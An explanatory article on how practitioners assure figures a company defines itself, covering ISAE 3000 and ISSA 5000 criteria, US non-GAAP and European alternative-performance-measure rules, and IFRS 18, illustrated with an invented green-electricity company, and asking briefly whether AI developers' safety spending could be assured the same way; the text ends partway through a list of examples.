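# Assuring company-defined metrics against a published basis of preparation, and whether AI safety spending could qualify

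## What it means to assure a figure the company defined itself

In assurance, an independent professional checks information that someone else has prepared and gives a written conclusion on it, so that its users can have more confidence in it. The best-known form is the audit of a company's financial statements. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards for this work, and its *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes an audit as one subset of assurance. Companies also seek assurance on figures outside the accounts, such as greenhouse gas emissions or the share of their electricity from renewable sources. Some of these figures are defined by a law or a recognised body, but for others the company writes the definition itself, publishes it beside the number, and pays an outside practitioner to report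 whether the number follows it.

A hypothetical company used 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity last year and reports that 75% of it was green. In a two-page note beside the figure, the company defines green electricity as power from its own solar panels, from a wind farm under contract, and from the ordinary grid if the company has bought renewable certificates for it. Each certificate is a tradable document that represents one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. The panels and the wind farm supplied 40 GWh, and the company bought certificates for another 35 GWh. It then hires an accounting firm to report on the 75% figure.

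The general international standard for such work is ISAE 3000 (Revised), reprinted as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2015). Under the standard, every assurance engagement has at least three parties. The company is the responsible party, because it answers for what is being measured. The accounting firm is the practitioner, and the investors and customers it expects to read its report are the intended users. The practitioner cannot be the responsible party or an intended user. The company can be an intended user, but not the only one.

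The underlying subject matter is the electricity the company used and where it came from. The two-page note contains the criteria, which are the rules and definitions for measuring the subject matter and reporting the result. Applying the criteria to the electricity produces the reported figure of 75%, which ISAE 3000 calls the "subject matter information". The practitioner gives a conclusion on that figure in a signed assurance report.

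In this example, the company wrote the criteria, did the measuring and hired the practitioner. ISAE 3000 permits this and describes it as common for a company's report on its own sustainability practices. A newer standard, ISSA 5000, applies to sustainability information for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance ISSA 5000*. ISAE 3000 stays in use for other subjects.

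### What counts as a misstatement

Under ISAE 3000, a misstatement is a difference between the reported figure and the figure the company would get by applying the criteria properly. Suppose the company's note allows only certificates from the reporting year, and the practitioner finds that 5 GWh of the certificates date from the year before. If the correct figure under the criteria is 70% and the company reported 75%, the misstatement is five percentage points, whether or not it was intentional. Omissions are also misstatements, for example if the note requires a separate figure for certificates and the company leaves it out. The practitioner then has to decide whether the misstatement is material. The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), a set of model reports by the board's staff, treats a misstatement as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence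 users' decisions.

Suppose a reader objects to counting certificates at all, because the company would have drawn the same power from the same grid without them. By that reader's definition, the green share is 40%. The gap between 70% and 40% is six times the certificate error, but none of it is a misstatement. Once the company has corrected its figure to 70%, the practitioner can sign a clean report, and the reader who thinks the true answer is 40% has no ground for calling the report wrong. A clean report means that the figure follows the company's definition in all material respects, not that the definition is the best available or the one a reader would have picked.

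Under ISAE 3000, the same underlying subject matter can have different criteria, which will produce different measurements. The standard's example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by counting the complaints it resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another by counting repeat purchases within three months of a first sale. Either measure could be the basis of an engagement.

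Before taking on the work, the practitioner must judge that the criteria, including the company's definition, are suitable, which means relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A clean report therefore implies that the definition meets a minimum standard, but not that it exceeds it. People disagree about how strict this standard is for a definition the company wrote itself.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

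A practitioner can give assurance at two levels. In a reasonable assurance engagement, which US standards call an examination, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion. For the invented company, the opinion would read roughly, "In our opinion, the company has properly prepared the green-energy share, in all material respects, on the basis of its published criteria."

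In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong than in a reasonable assurance engagement. The practitioner concludes, in negative form, that on the evidence obtained "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the share departs materially from the criteria. Because this means only that the practitioner found no material departure, its value depends on how thoroughly they looked.

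Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner giving limited rather than reasonable assurance may rely more on questions to staff and comparisons between figures, check fewer items, do little or no testing of the company's internal controls, and work from quarterly totals where reasonable assurance would call for monthly ones. For the green-energy share, that might mean asking the energy manager how the company calculated the number, comparing it with last year's, and tracing a handful of certificates. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance would also have to evaluate the design of the controls over the figure and confirm that the company had put them into operation. If something suggests a material error during a limited assurance engagement, though, the practitioner has to keep investigating until the doubt is settled.

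Limited assurance ranges from work that raises users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to work that stops just short of reasonable assurance. Two limited conclusions with identical wording can therefore rest on quite different amounts of checking, and readers have little way of telling the difference without a summary of the work. For this reason, ISAE 3000 requires the report to include a summary, along with a statement that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

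Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a company cannot make a vague definition acceptable by choosing limited assurance, the cheaper service.

If the practitioner finds a material misstatement that the company will not correct, they have to change their conclusion. In a qualified conclusion, they accept the figure "except for" the problem. If the misstatement is also pervasive, they reject the figure in an adverse conclusion. If they could not get enough evidence and the possible effect is both material and pervasive, they disclaim a conclusion.

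### Where the criteria come from and where readers find them

Established criteria come from a law or regulation, or from a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent process. A practitioner may presume that they are suitable if they are relevant to the intended users' needs and nothing suggests otherwise. The practitioner can't presume this of criteria the company wrote itself and has to assess them on their merits, which affects how much work is needed before the engagement can start.

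In practice, criteria often combine an outside law or standard with the company's own account of how it applies it. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) suggests that practitioners thinking of using a law as criteria ask whether two materially different presentations of the same subject could both count as "properly prepared" under it. If they could, the law is too vague on its own, and management has to write down how it has applied the law to its own business and why. The practitioner's opinion then refers to both the law and management's document. Similarly, a company reporting greenhouse gas figures can follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of accounting rules for emissions, and add its own basis of calculation. ICAEW makes a similar point about the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, which a company has to turn into specific control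 objectives before anyone can give assurance against it.

In accounting, a basis of preparation is the document that states the criteria, boundaries and methods behind a figure. For the green-energy share, it would normally give the reporting period and the sites included, what counts as green, what the numerator and denominator include, which meters, invoices and certificates supply the data, how the company estimates missing readings, and what has changed since last year. If a figure depends heavily on estimates, the document should disclose that. In one of the IAASB staff's model reports, a fictional company's basis of preparation covers scope 3 emissions, those from its suppliers and customers, and sets out the sources of uncertainty in the estimates.

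Seemingly routine details in a basis of preparation can change the figure considerably. If the invented company left out leased offices that used 10 GWh of ordinary grid power, its 70 GWh of green electricity would be 78% of the total instead of 70%. A practitioner could find either figure free of misstatement, depending on whether the basis of preparation included those offices.

Intended users need access to the criteria to know what the figure measures. ISAE 3000 lists four ways to make criteria available: the company can publish them, the company can set them out clearly alongside the figure, the practitioner can set them out in the assurance report, or they can already be generally understood, as with measuring time in hours and minutes. General understanding is not enough for a phrase like "green energy", which different companies can reasonably define in different ways. If only particular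 users can see the criteria, for instance because they are terms in a contract, the assurance report must warn that the figure may not suit other purposes.

The assurance report must also identify the criteria. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of ISAE 3000, it may be relevant to disclose whether the criteria are established and, if not, why the practitioner considers them suitable, but this is not required in every case. A compliant report can therefore name the company's basis of preparation without explaining why the practitioner considered it suitable.

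### How common the practice is

The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and its partners AICPA and CIMA track sustainability assurance at about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions every year. IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026) gives the main results for reporting year 2024. Morrison's *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (2026) adds the split by assurance level and figures for the 100 largest US companies. The earlier years in the table come from IFAC's *The State of Play* (2025).

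| | World, 2019 | World, 2023 | World, 2024 | US, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with assurance on at least some sustainability information | 51% | 73% | 75% | 88% |
| Share of assurance at the limited level | 83% | 82% | 83% | 99% |
| Share of assurance from audit firms | 63% | 55% | 59% | 32% |

IFAC presents the 75% as a share of all companies in the survey, while Morrison presents it as a share of those that report sustainability information. Since 97% of the companies report some, the two interpretations differ by two or three percentage points at most.

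Assurance has become much more common since 2019, but the share that is limited rather than reasonable has hardly changed. Companies with assurance on "at least some" of their information also differ in what they have assured. In the 2023 data, 99% of the companies with assurance had it on greenhouse gas figures and only 58% on governance figures. Nearly two-thirds of the reasonable assurance covered only greenhouse gas figures, so the higher level was concentrated in an area with well-known outside rules.

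New legal requirements account for much of the latest rise. Morrison notes that the study attributes it largely to Turkey and India. In Turkey, which adopted international sustainability reporting standards for 2024, the share of disclosing companies with assurance rose from 67% to 86% in a year, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Standardization of sustainability reporting improves, but obstacles remain*. Such mandates come with established criteria, so some of the growth in the 75% figure comes from assurance against criteria that companies did not write. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often practitioners accept companies' own definitions.

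For 2023, IFAC identified only four modified conclusions among 1,219 assurance reports. Companies' original figures may have contained errors more often than this suggests, because a company that corrects its errors before the practitioner signs still gets a clean report. The invented company did this when it corrected its figure from 75% to 70%.

An AI developer that wanted to report how much it spends on making its systems safe would have to define that spending itself, as the company did with its green-energy figure, because no standard definition exists. It is an open question whether a practitioner could accept that definition as suitable, and what the developer would have to publish beside the figure for an outsider to use it.

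## The case that published company-written criteria can be enough

International standard-setters already allow practitioners to accept a definition that the company wrote itself, if it is suitable and the intended users can read it.

One argument for these rules is that someone has to define a new subject before anyone can measure it. The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that a company might find no outside criteria to use because it works in a specialised industry with unusual circumstances, or because the frameworks for its subject are still developing. If practitioners could work only with established criteria, these companies would still publish figures, but no practitioner would check them. Practitioners can examine metrics that a company defined itself, as an accounting firm did with Meta's content-moderation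 metrics.

If a company advertises "mostly green power" without defining it, nobody can check the claim. Publishing the definition and the quantities behind the figure lets a reader who objects to renewable certificates subtract them and work out the 40%.

Outside criteria also leave room for choice. A practitioner may presume that a law or a recognised framework is suitable even if it offers several options that lead to different measurements. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), a reprint of the new sustainability standard, also lets companies fill gaps in an incomplete framework with their own criteria. On this view, a company's judgement affects most reported figures, and it is better for the company to write down its choices and have a practitioner test them.

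How good this case is depends on how demanding the test is, and on whether practitioners turn away definitions that fail it.

### The five characteristics

ISSA 5000 uses the same five characteristics of suitable criteria as ISAE 3000, with almost the same definitions. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the invented company's note on green electricity.

| Characteristic | What suitable criteria do | A version of the note that would fail |
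|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Produce information that helps intended users make decisions | It measures the share of sites with at least one solar panel, when customers want to know how much green power the company uses |
| Completeness | Produce information that does not omit factors that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions | It leaves out leased offices and does not require the company to disclose this |
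| Reliability | Allow different practitioners to measure reasonably consistently in similar circumstances | It counts power from "mostly renewable" suppliers without giving a threshold |
| Neutrality | Produce information that is free from bias, as appropriate in the circumstances | It lets the company pick whichever of two methods gives the higher share each year |
| Understandability | Produce information that intended users can understand | It relies on terms in supply contracts that users have never seen |

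ISAE 3000 also rules out vague descriptions of expectations and judgements of an individual's experiences as criteria. "Power that we consider responsibly sourced" would be too vague, because two people could apply it honestly and get different answers.

The test does not require a figure to be exact. In one example in the IAASB's guide, a company uses its own method to estimate its market share from its sales data and its competitors' accounts. The practitioner may be able to accept the method if it gives a fair indication of that share. The company would then have to disclose its assumptions, data sources and adjustments, because they are part of the criteria. The example appears under the heading "Criteria that are not reliable", so the difference between a method that passes and one that fails is evidently small.

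However, undisclosed uncertainty can make criteria irrelevant. In another example, a retailer surveys some of its customers about its reputation. Investors may not find the result useful unless they know how the retailer chose its sample and what percentage of customers it covered. Criteria that require the retailer to publish these details may be suitable even if criteria that only produce a score are not.

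Whether criteria are complete depends on what the figure is meant to cover. In the guide's own green-energy example, a company first reports the green share of the energy it uses to manufacture its products. The next year, it adds the energy its major suppliers use to produce its raw materials. The original criteria may have been complete for the first figure, but they are incomplete for the second because they don't define a major supplier or specify which of the suppliers' facilities count. The practitioner has to settle both points before accepting the wider engagement.

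A company can also bias a figure through how it collects or presents the data. Neutral criteria for an employee survey may have to cover the wording of the questions and require the company to publish unfavourable answers as well as favourable ones. If the company graphs its results, the criteria may need principles of presentation that stop it from choosing an axis that flattens an unwelcome trend.

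Some of these characteristics can conflict. For example, a note that covers every exception may be too long for its readers to follow. ISAE 3000 leaves the relative importance of each characteristic to the practitioner's professional judgement, and that importance can vary between settings even when the criteria are the same. Criteria that a regulator requires for its own purposes may not suit a wider group of readers. This flexibility lets practitioners assure new subjects, but it also means two competent practitioners could disagree about the same definition. There is evidence that practitioners apply the test unevenly.

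### Extra scrutiny for criteria the company wrote

ISAE 3000 lists six possible sources of criteria. Those set by law or issued by recognised expert bodies are established criteria. Criteria may also come from a group that does not follow a transparent process, from scholarly journals or books, or from a business that sells them as a proprietary product. Finally, someone may design them specifically for the figure in question, as the invented company did.

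Only established criteria are presumed suitable, so neither rules that an industry group agrees in private nor a company's own note gets that presumption. FRAS Canada's *Suitable criteria* makes the same distinction. It directs practitioners to extra guidance for frameworks that are neither established nor prescribed by law, and for frameworks with principles too general to serve as criteria on their own.

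The IAASB acknowledges in its *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised) to Sustainability* (2021) that companies often use criteria they wrote themselves, and that this may give management more opportunity for bias. Its 2025 guide adds that a company may produce incomplete or misleading criteria, intentionally or not, for example by choosing only those that make it look attractive. The board advises practitioners to be particularly careful about the neutrality of company-written criteria. It also sees a possible sign of bias when a company alters an established framework so that it differs from what others in its sector use.

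Under ISAE 3000, criteria designed for a particular figure are unsuitable if the figure or the assurance report would mislead the intended users. This is separate from the requirement to make the criteria available, so publishing a definition isn't enough to satisfy it. Suppose a practitioner believed the invented company's customers would take "70% green" to mean that 70% of its power came from its own panels and the wind farm. The practitioner could object to the definition, even though the note beside the figure plainly mentions certificates. The company might then have to report certificates separately or rename the figure.

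Under ISAE 3000, it is also desirable for the intended users or the engaging party to acknowledge that specially designed criteria suit the users' purposes. The engaging party is whoever hires the practitioner, often the company that wrote the criteria. The company's acknowledgement adds little because it has already chosen the definition, so one from customers or investors would be much better evidence. If nobody gives an acknowledgement, the practitioner may have to do more to assess the criteria or include more information about them in the report.

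Who chose the criteria also matters for another condition, that the engagement has a rational purpose. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of ISAE 3000, a rational purpose is more likely if the intended users selected the criteria or helped to select them. The practitioner may also consider how much judgement the criteria involve and how much scope for bias they leave when applied.

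ISSA 5000 and its guide give practitioners more ways to judge whether company-written criteria are relevant. The IAASB considers them more likely to be relevant if they come from a rigorous internal process with direct input from both the intended users and the people who oversee the company, such as its board. The practitioner may also consider whether the company uses the figure in its own decisions. If managers never consult the green share when they buy electricity, the practitioner may ask why the company reports it, and whether the company chose it because it is flattering or easy to assure.

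Readers should also be able to find out who wrote the definition. Under ISSA 5000, the engagement terms must make management responsible for describing the criteria in the reported information and for disclosing who developed them if that is not readily apparent.

Much of this is advice rather than a requirement. Both standards make the five characteristics part of a binding requirement. In ISAE 3000, the passages on users' acknowledgement and on who chose the criteria are explanatory material, which does not impose requirements by itself, and the IAASB describes its guide as non-authoritative. A practitioner therefore has to conclude that a company's definition is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, but does not have to establish that any user helped write it.

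### Confidential information and changing definitions

A company that writes its own criteria could write them so that it can leave out awkward information. Under the IAASB's guide, however, the practitioner may find that criteria are not relevant or complete enough if they let a company withhold information because it is confidential or might damage the company's reputation.

The guide describes two situations in which such an exemption may be acceptable. An established framework might allow it in extremely rare cases, where the harm from disclosure would reasonably be expected to outweigh the public benefit. A law might also forbid disclosure, for instance to protect an investigation into a suspected illegal act. Both exemptions come from outside the company, so a company that writes itself a broader one cannot rely on the presumption that would support them. If the criteria contain no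 exemption and the company withholds the information anyway, the practitioner would ordinarily treat the omission as a misstatement and consider whether it is material.

Measurement methods are harder to keep private when a company writes its own criteria. A company that follows an outside framework may set out its chosen methods for applying that framework in separate reporting policies. When the company writes the criteria itself, the IAASB expects the criteria to specify the methods directly. Users need access to the criteria, so they should be able to see the methods too.

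A company might also keep changing its definition to protect its results. Suppose that in the year after its corrected figure of 70%, the invented company again uses 100 GWh, gets 40 GWh from its panels and the wind farm, and buys certificates for only 25 GWh. Its green share falls to 65%. If it rewrites its note to exclude the leased offices, which used 10 GWh of ordinary grid power, the share becomes 65 out of 90 GWh, or 72%, and the company can report a small rise instead of a fall.

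Under the IAASB's guide, criteria are not neutral if a company changes them arbitrarily to remove negative aspects of its performance. A practitioner applying ISSA 5000 may consider whether the company has a reasonable basis for the change and has explained it well enough, and whether its changes always make the results look better. Recalculating the previous year's figure helps expose a change like this one. Without the leased offices, that figure would have been 78%, so readers would see a fall of six percentage points instead of a rise of two.

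However, the IAASB accepts that company-written criteria can remain suitable as the company refines them, as long as each change has a justifiable reason and the company clearly discloses it. Some temporary loss of comparability may be acceptable if the new definition will be more relevant in the long run. Under the guide, a company should give more justification for changing mature criteria, including an acknowledgement from the intended users that the criteria suit their purposes. This goes further than ISAE 3000, under which the company's own acknowledgement would be enough.

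### When the practitioner can refuse

The practitioner tests the criteria twice. The first test is one of several preconditions for accepting the engagement. Others include that the practitioner expects to be able to obtain the evidence needed and finds that the engagement has a rational purpose.

Before accepting the engagement, the practitioner relies on preliminary knowledge and discussions with the company. For company-written criteria, the IAASB suggests asking why the company needed its own, how it developed them, and whether it identified what the intended users need. Because these criteria require more scrutiny, the practitioner may also do some of the detailed work that would normally wait until after acceptance.

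If the criteria are unsuitable, the practitioner discusses them with the engaging party. The company may be able to fix them, for example by setting a threshold for "mostly renewable". If it cannot or will not make the changes needed to meet the preconditions, ISAE 3000 forbids the practitioner from accepting the work as an assurance engagement, unless a law requires it. An engagement accepted only because of such a law does not comply with ISAE 3000, and the report cannot refer to the standard.

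According to the IAASB's guide, the practitioner may help to document criteria that the company has already developed, but ethical rules prohibit them from taking over management's responsibility for selecting or developing the criteria. A company that is unsure whether its criteria would pass can pay for a readiness assessment, a separate service in which the practitioner looks for obstacles without promising to accept the assurance work. Advice given during this assessment can threaten the practitioner's independence in a later assurance engagement, so they have to evaluate and address that risk first.

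The second test comes after acceptance, when the practitioner knows more about the company. Under ISAE 3000 it is part of planning the engagement, and under ISSA 5000 it is part of the risk assessment, in which the practitioner works out how the information could be materially wrong. That assessment may include examining how the company develops its own criteria and what controls it has over the process.

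A definition that seemed sound can still fail the second test. For example, the practitioner might discover that sites interpret the certificate rule differently. The practitioner must then discuss whether the company can resolve the problem. If the criteria remain unsuitable, the practitioner must consider withdrawing, where the law allows. A practitioner who continues cannot issue a clean report and must give a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion or a disclaimer. If the intended users are likely to be misled, ISSA 5000 points to a qualified or adverse conclusion, depending on how material and pervasive the problem is.

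### Narrowing the scope or lowering the assurance

If the criteria for one part of a subject are unsuitable, a practitioner may still be able to give assurance on the rest. Suppose the invented company's rule for certificates is unsuitable but its rules for solar and wind power are suitable. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner could report on only the 40 GWh from solar and wind, but might then have to make clear in the report that it does not cover all of the company's green electricity.

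A company could use this option to have only its good news assured. ISAE 3000 suggests that practitioners consider whether the selected part meets the needs of users as a group, and whether the company has left out more significant activities with less favourable results. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of ISSA 5000 says a scope may be inappropriate if, for example, it covers information users may see as positive but excludes missed targets. The IAASB's guide goes further, citing an engagement that excludes the topics most relevant to users as an example of one without a rational purpose.

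As with criteria, an underlying subject matter that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance. The subject matter must be identifiable, and it must be possible to measure it consistently against the criteria and gather evidence about the result. A company's greenhouse gas emissions generally meet these conditions, because there are widely accepted definitions and methods for measuring or estimating them. The IAASB's guide contrasts this with the company's effect on global temperature, which might not qualify because one company's contribution is hard to separate from everything else that affects the climate.

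If nobody can identify what the company is supposed to measure, or if competent people applying the criteria would get very different results, there is no correct measurement for the evidence to support, even in an engagement that involves fewer checks.

Limited assurance also depends on further evidence being available if something looks wrong. ISSA 5000 therefore sets the same requirement for available and accessible evidence for limited and reasonable assurance. Under ISAE 3000, a company cannot justify switching from reasonable to limited assurance partway through by saying it lacks the evidence for reasonable assurance. Under the IAASB's guide, a new engagement may similarly mislead users, and so have no rational purpose, if management asks for limited assurance to avoid a qualified opinion at the reasonable level.

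### Where the rules apply

The current ISAE 3000 applies to assurance reports dated on or after 15 December 2015, so practitioners have been applying its test for more than a decade. ISSA 5000 is only now coming into force. Its effective date is 15 December 2026, so for companies that report by calendar year it first covers 2027, although practitioners may apply it earlier.

The IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* lists 16 jurisdictions that had adopted the standard or a local equivalent by February 2026, including Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Some chose different start dates, with Australia's version covering periods beginning on or after 1 January 2025 and Canada's generally covering those beginning on or after 15 December 2027. China, Germany and India were among those still adopting it. France, Spain and several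 other European countries were waiting to see what standards the European Commission would set for mandatory limited assurance.

In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for this kind of work. Its 1986 attestation standards already accepted criteria that did not come from a recognised body, provided the criteria were reasonable and the company's presentation stated them clearly and fully enough for a knowledgeable reader to understand. The modern general standard, AT-C 105, requires criteria to be available to users and suitable, which it describes as relevant, objective, measurable and complete. Objective means free from bias, and measurable means the criteria allow reasonably consistent measurement, so these two correspond closely to neutrality and reliability in the international standards.

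In February 2026, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board was working to bring the attestation standards that apply to sustainability information closer to ISSA 5000. Practitioners use the AICPA standards for sustainability work at both listed and unlisted companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the audits of listed companies, writes its own standards under a mandate from Congress and does not adopt the IAASB's.

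## The case that a company's own measure must be tied to figures others define

Securities regulators and accounting standard-setters also let companies define their own measures, but they often want more than a published definition. For profit figures, they require the company to reconcile its measure to a figure defined by someone else's rules, showing step by step how the two differ.

Suppose the invented company made an operating profit of €80 million last year under the accounting rules, but announces an "adjusted operating profit" of €100 million, which it defines as operating profit before exceptional costs. The definition is public, but readers still don't know which costs the company excluded. A reconciliation would show that the €20 million gap consists of €12 million of restructuring costs and an €8 million write-down of a factory. A reader who regards restructuring as an ordinary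 cost of business can then subtract the €12 million and use €88 million.

The €80 million also depends on the company's judgement, because accounts involve many estimates. But others wrote the rules for it, and an auditor has tested it. On this view, a company's own measure is safe to use only if readers can trace it to such a figure.

US regulators call the €100 million a non-GAAP measure because it departs from generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). European regulators call it an alternative performance measure.

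### The US rules

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress told the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to write rules on these measures. The SEC adopted Regulation G and Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K in 2003. KPMG's *Non-GAAP financial measures* (2026), a handbook for companies, reproduces both.

Regulation G applies whenever a company with SEC-registered securities makes a non-GAAP measure public. The company must give the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a numerical reconciliation between the two, though for forecasts it must do so only as far as it can without unreasonable effort. The regulation also prohibits a measure that is materially misleading when read with the information around it.

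Item 10(e) sets further conditions for documents filed with the SEC, such as annual reports. The company must present the GAAP figure at least as prominently as its own and explain why management thinks its own figure is useful to investors. It may not exclude a cost from a performance measure as "non-recurring" if it had a similar cost in the past two years or is reasonably likely to have another within the next two years.

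Item 10(e) also bars companies from putting non-GAAP measures in the financial statements or their notes, so the audit opinion does not cover these measures. Auditors read the rest of the annual report for material inconsistencies with the audited figures, but that is much less work than assuring an adjusted profit.

Other figures, such as the number of active users, staff turnover or total energy consumed, have no GAAP equivalent. In January 2020, the SEC issued guidance on using such metrics in management's discussion and analysis, the part of the annual report in which managers explain the results. The SEC generally expects a company to define the metric, explain the calculation, and state why the metric is useful to investors and how management uses it. A company that changes its method should consider disclosing the change, the reason for it and its effect on the figure. It may also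 need to recalculate earlier figures.

This guidance doesn't call for a reconciliation, because there may be nothing to reconcile the metric to. The SEC's approach to a figure like the green-energy share is close to the view that a published definition can be enough, except that the SEC doesn't require an outside practitioner to check the result.

Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K could change. In January 2026, the SEC's chairman announced that the agency was seeking comments on reforming the regulation. According to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*, officials were most interested in specific recommendations to reduce immaterial disclosures.

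### Measures that mislead even with full disclosure

The SEC's staff consider reconciliation an incomplete safeguard. In interpretation 100.06 of the non-GAAP rules, they say that some measures could be so misleading that even extensive, detailed disclosure of every adjustment would not fix the problem. The staff revised their interpretations on 13 December 2022, and JD Supra's *SEC releases updates to non-GAAP C&DIs* lists five that changed.

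Three of the other revised interpretations describe how this can happen. Under 100.01, a performance measure could mislead if it leaves out normal, recurring cash expenses the company needs to run its business. The staff treat an expense as recurring even if it occurs only occasionally and at irregular intervals. Interpretation 100.04 covers accounting methods a company tailors to itself, such as counting subscription revenue when it bills customers instead of as it earns the revenue. Interpretation 100.05 covers labels that don't match what a measure contains, such as "gross profit" for a figure the company has not calculated as GAAP requires.

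These staff views do not have the force of SEC rules, but the staff act on them when they review companies' filings. Free Writings' *Understanding the requirements related to the use of non-GAAP financial measures* (2025) ranks potentially misleading measures as the most frequent concern in the SEC's recent comment letters on non-GAAP measures, ahead of giving those measures undue prominence.

Companies may find it hard to predict which measures SEC staff will reject. Thomson Reuters' *SEC officials we are not done talking about non-GAAP measures* quotes an SEC official who said in December 2025 that companies don't always understand why the staff considered a measure potentially misleading. Investors get some protection from the rule that disclosure can't fix every misleading measure, but someone has to judge each case.

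### The European guidelines

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published its *Guidelines on Alternative Performance Measures* in 2015. The guidelines cover financial measures of performance, position or cash flow that the accounting framework does not define, including sales per square metre. According to *ESMA publishes Q&A to clarify application of its guidelines*, they have applied since 3 July 2016 to prospectuses and to the regulated information that listed companies publish, but not to financial statements.

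Under the guidelines, a company should define each measure and its components, explain why it uses the measure, and reconcile it to the most directly reconcilable figure in the financial statements. It should not display the measure more prominently than the figures from those statements. It should keep the definition consistent over time and, if the definition changes, explain why and restate the earlier figures.

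ESMA also says in its guidelines that companies should avoid overly optimistic names, such as "guaranteed profit", and should not mislabel costs as non-recurring. It notes that restructuring costs and impairment losses can rarely be called non-recurring if they affected past periods and will affect future ones. The invented company's "exceptional costs" are of these two kinds.

### IFRS 18 and the move into the audit

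The US and European rules regulate company-defined profit measures outside the financial statements. IFRS 18, a new international accounting standard, brings many of these measures into the statements. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which is separate from the IAASB, published the standard in April 2024. The standard applies to periods beginning on or after 1 January 2027.

IFRS 18 calls the figures it covers management-defined performance measures. A figure is one if it meets all of these tests:

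- It is a subtotal of income and expenses.
- The company uses it in public communications outside the financial statements.
- The company uses it to communicate management's view of an aspect of the financial performance of the company as a whole.
- Accounting standards do not specifically require it, and it is not on a list of common subtotals, such as gross profit, that IFRS 18 exempts.

Under IFRS 18, a company that uses such a subtotal in public is presumed to be communicating management's view unless it has evidence to the contrary. Press releases and investor presentations generally count as public communications, but spoken remarks and social media posts do not. In June 2026, the IFRS Interpretations Committee, which answers questions about applying the standards, tentatively decided that confidential presentations to a few identifiable investors don't count either.

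A company must disclose all its management-defined performance measures in a single note to the financial statements. For each one, it must explain what aspect of performance the measure is meant to show, why management considers it useful and how the company calculates it. It must also reconcile the measure to the most directly comparable subtotal or total specified by the accounting standards, and show how each adjustment affects tax and the share of profit belonging to outside shareholders in its subsidiaries.

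The invented company's reconciliation might look like this if the tax rate is 25% and outside shareholders own a third of the subsidiary that has the factory.

| € million | Amount | Tax effect | Effect on outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit | 100 | | |
| Restructuring costs | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| Write-down of a factory | −8 | 2 | 2 |
| Operating profit under IFRS 18 | 80 | | |

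The two costs reduced profit by €15 million after €5 million of tax relief. Outside shareholders bore €2 million of that, so the company's own shareholders bore €13 million. A reader who sees only the headline figure might assume that the adjustments were worth the full €20 million to the company's own shareholders.

IFRS 18 also makes the last row of the table more useful by defining operating profit and one other new subtotal. International standards did not previously define operating profit, so two companies could reconcile their measures to subtotals with the same name but different contents. ESMA (2026) expects the new subtotals to make companies' performance easier to compare.

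Companies' own measures remain hard to compare, and the note must state that they represent management's view and are not necessarily comparable with measures of the same or a similar name at other companies. If a company changes how it calculates a measure, it must explain the change, the reasons for it and its effects, and restate the earlier figures unless that is impracticable.

EY's *A closer look at IFRS 18* (2026) explains that these measures will generally be subject to audit and to more scrutiny from regulators, because the audit covers the notes to the financial statements. The same disclosures will appear in interim financial statements, which auditors often only review or don't check at all. Brian O'Donovan, KPMG's global IFRS leader, says that nearly all public companies use such measures.

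The auditor will have to consider whether the company calculated the measure as described, reconciled it correctly and labelled it in a way that does not mislead. The auditor will not judge whether €100 million is a better guide to the company's performance than €80 million. In this respect, IFRS 18 is less demanding than ISAE 3000, under which a practitioner must first decide whether the definition itself is suitable. The IASB placed no specific restriction on how a company calculates its measure because it thought restrictions might prevent companies from disclosing measures that users find useful.

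Moving measures into the accounts can also open gaps in other rules. Canada's securities rules define a non-GAAP measure partly by its absence from the financial statements. Once adjusted profit appeared in the IFRS 18 note, a company could have argued that those rules no longer applied when it repeated the figure in a press release. Mondaq's *The Canadian Securities Administrators Publish Final Amendments* (2026) reports that regulators closed this gap in October 2026, with changes due to take effect on 29 December.

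### Income and expenses that never happened

A reconciliation is easiest to use when the company has only removed amounts that appear in its accounts. Cooper (2026), in *IFRS 18 MPMs*, suggests that many investors assume adjusted profit is always calculated this way. He identifies six kinds of adjustment, and only one just removes whole items of recognised income or expense. In others, the company excludes part of an item on a basis it defined itself, or applies a different accounting method, sometimes one that international standards do not permit. The most extreme kind adds income or expenses from events that never happened.

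The Interpretations Committee discussed this last kind in June 2026. Someone had asked whether a measure could qualify under IFRS 18 if it included "hypothetical" income and expenses, meaning amounts that the company has not recognised in its accounts and never will. The staff paper, the IFRS Foundation's *Management-defined Performance Measures* (2026), gives three examples:

- A property company multiplies its last month's rent by 12, as if it had charged that rent all year.
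- A company estimates what its net profit would have been without a pandemic or a war.
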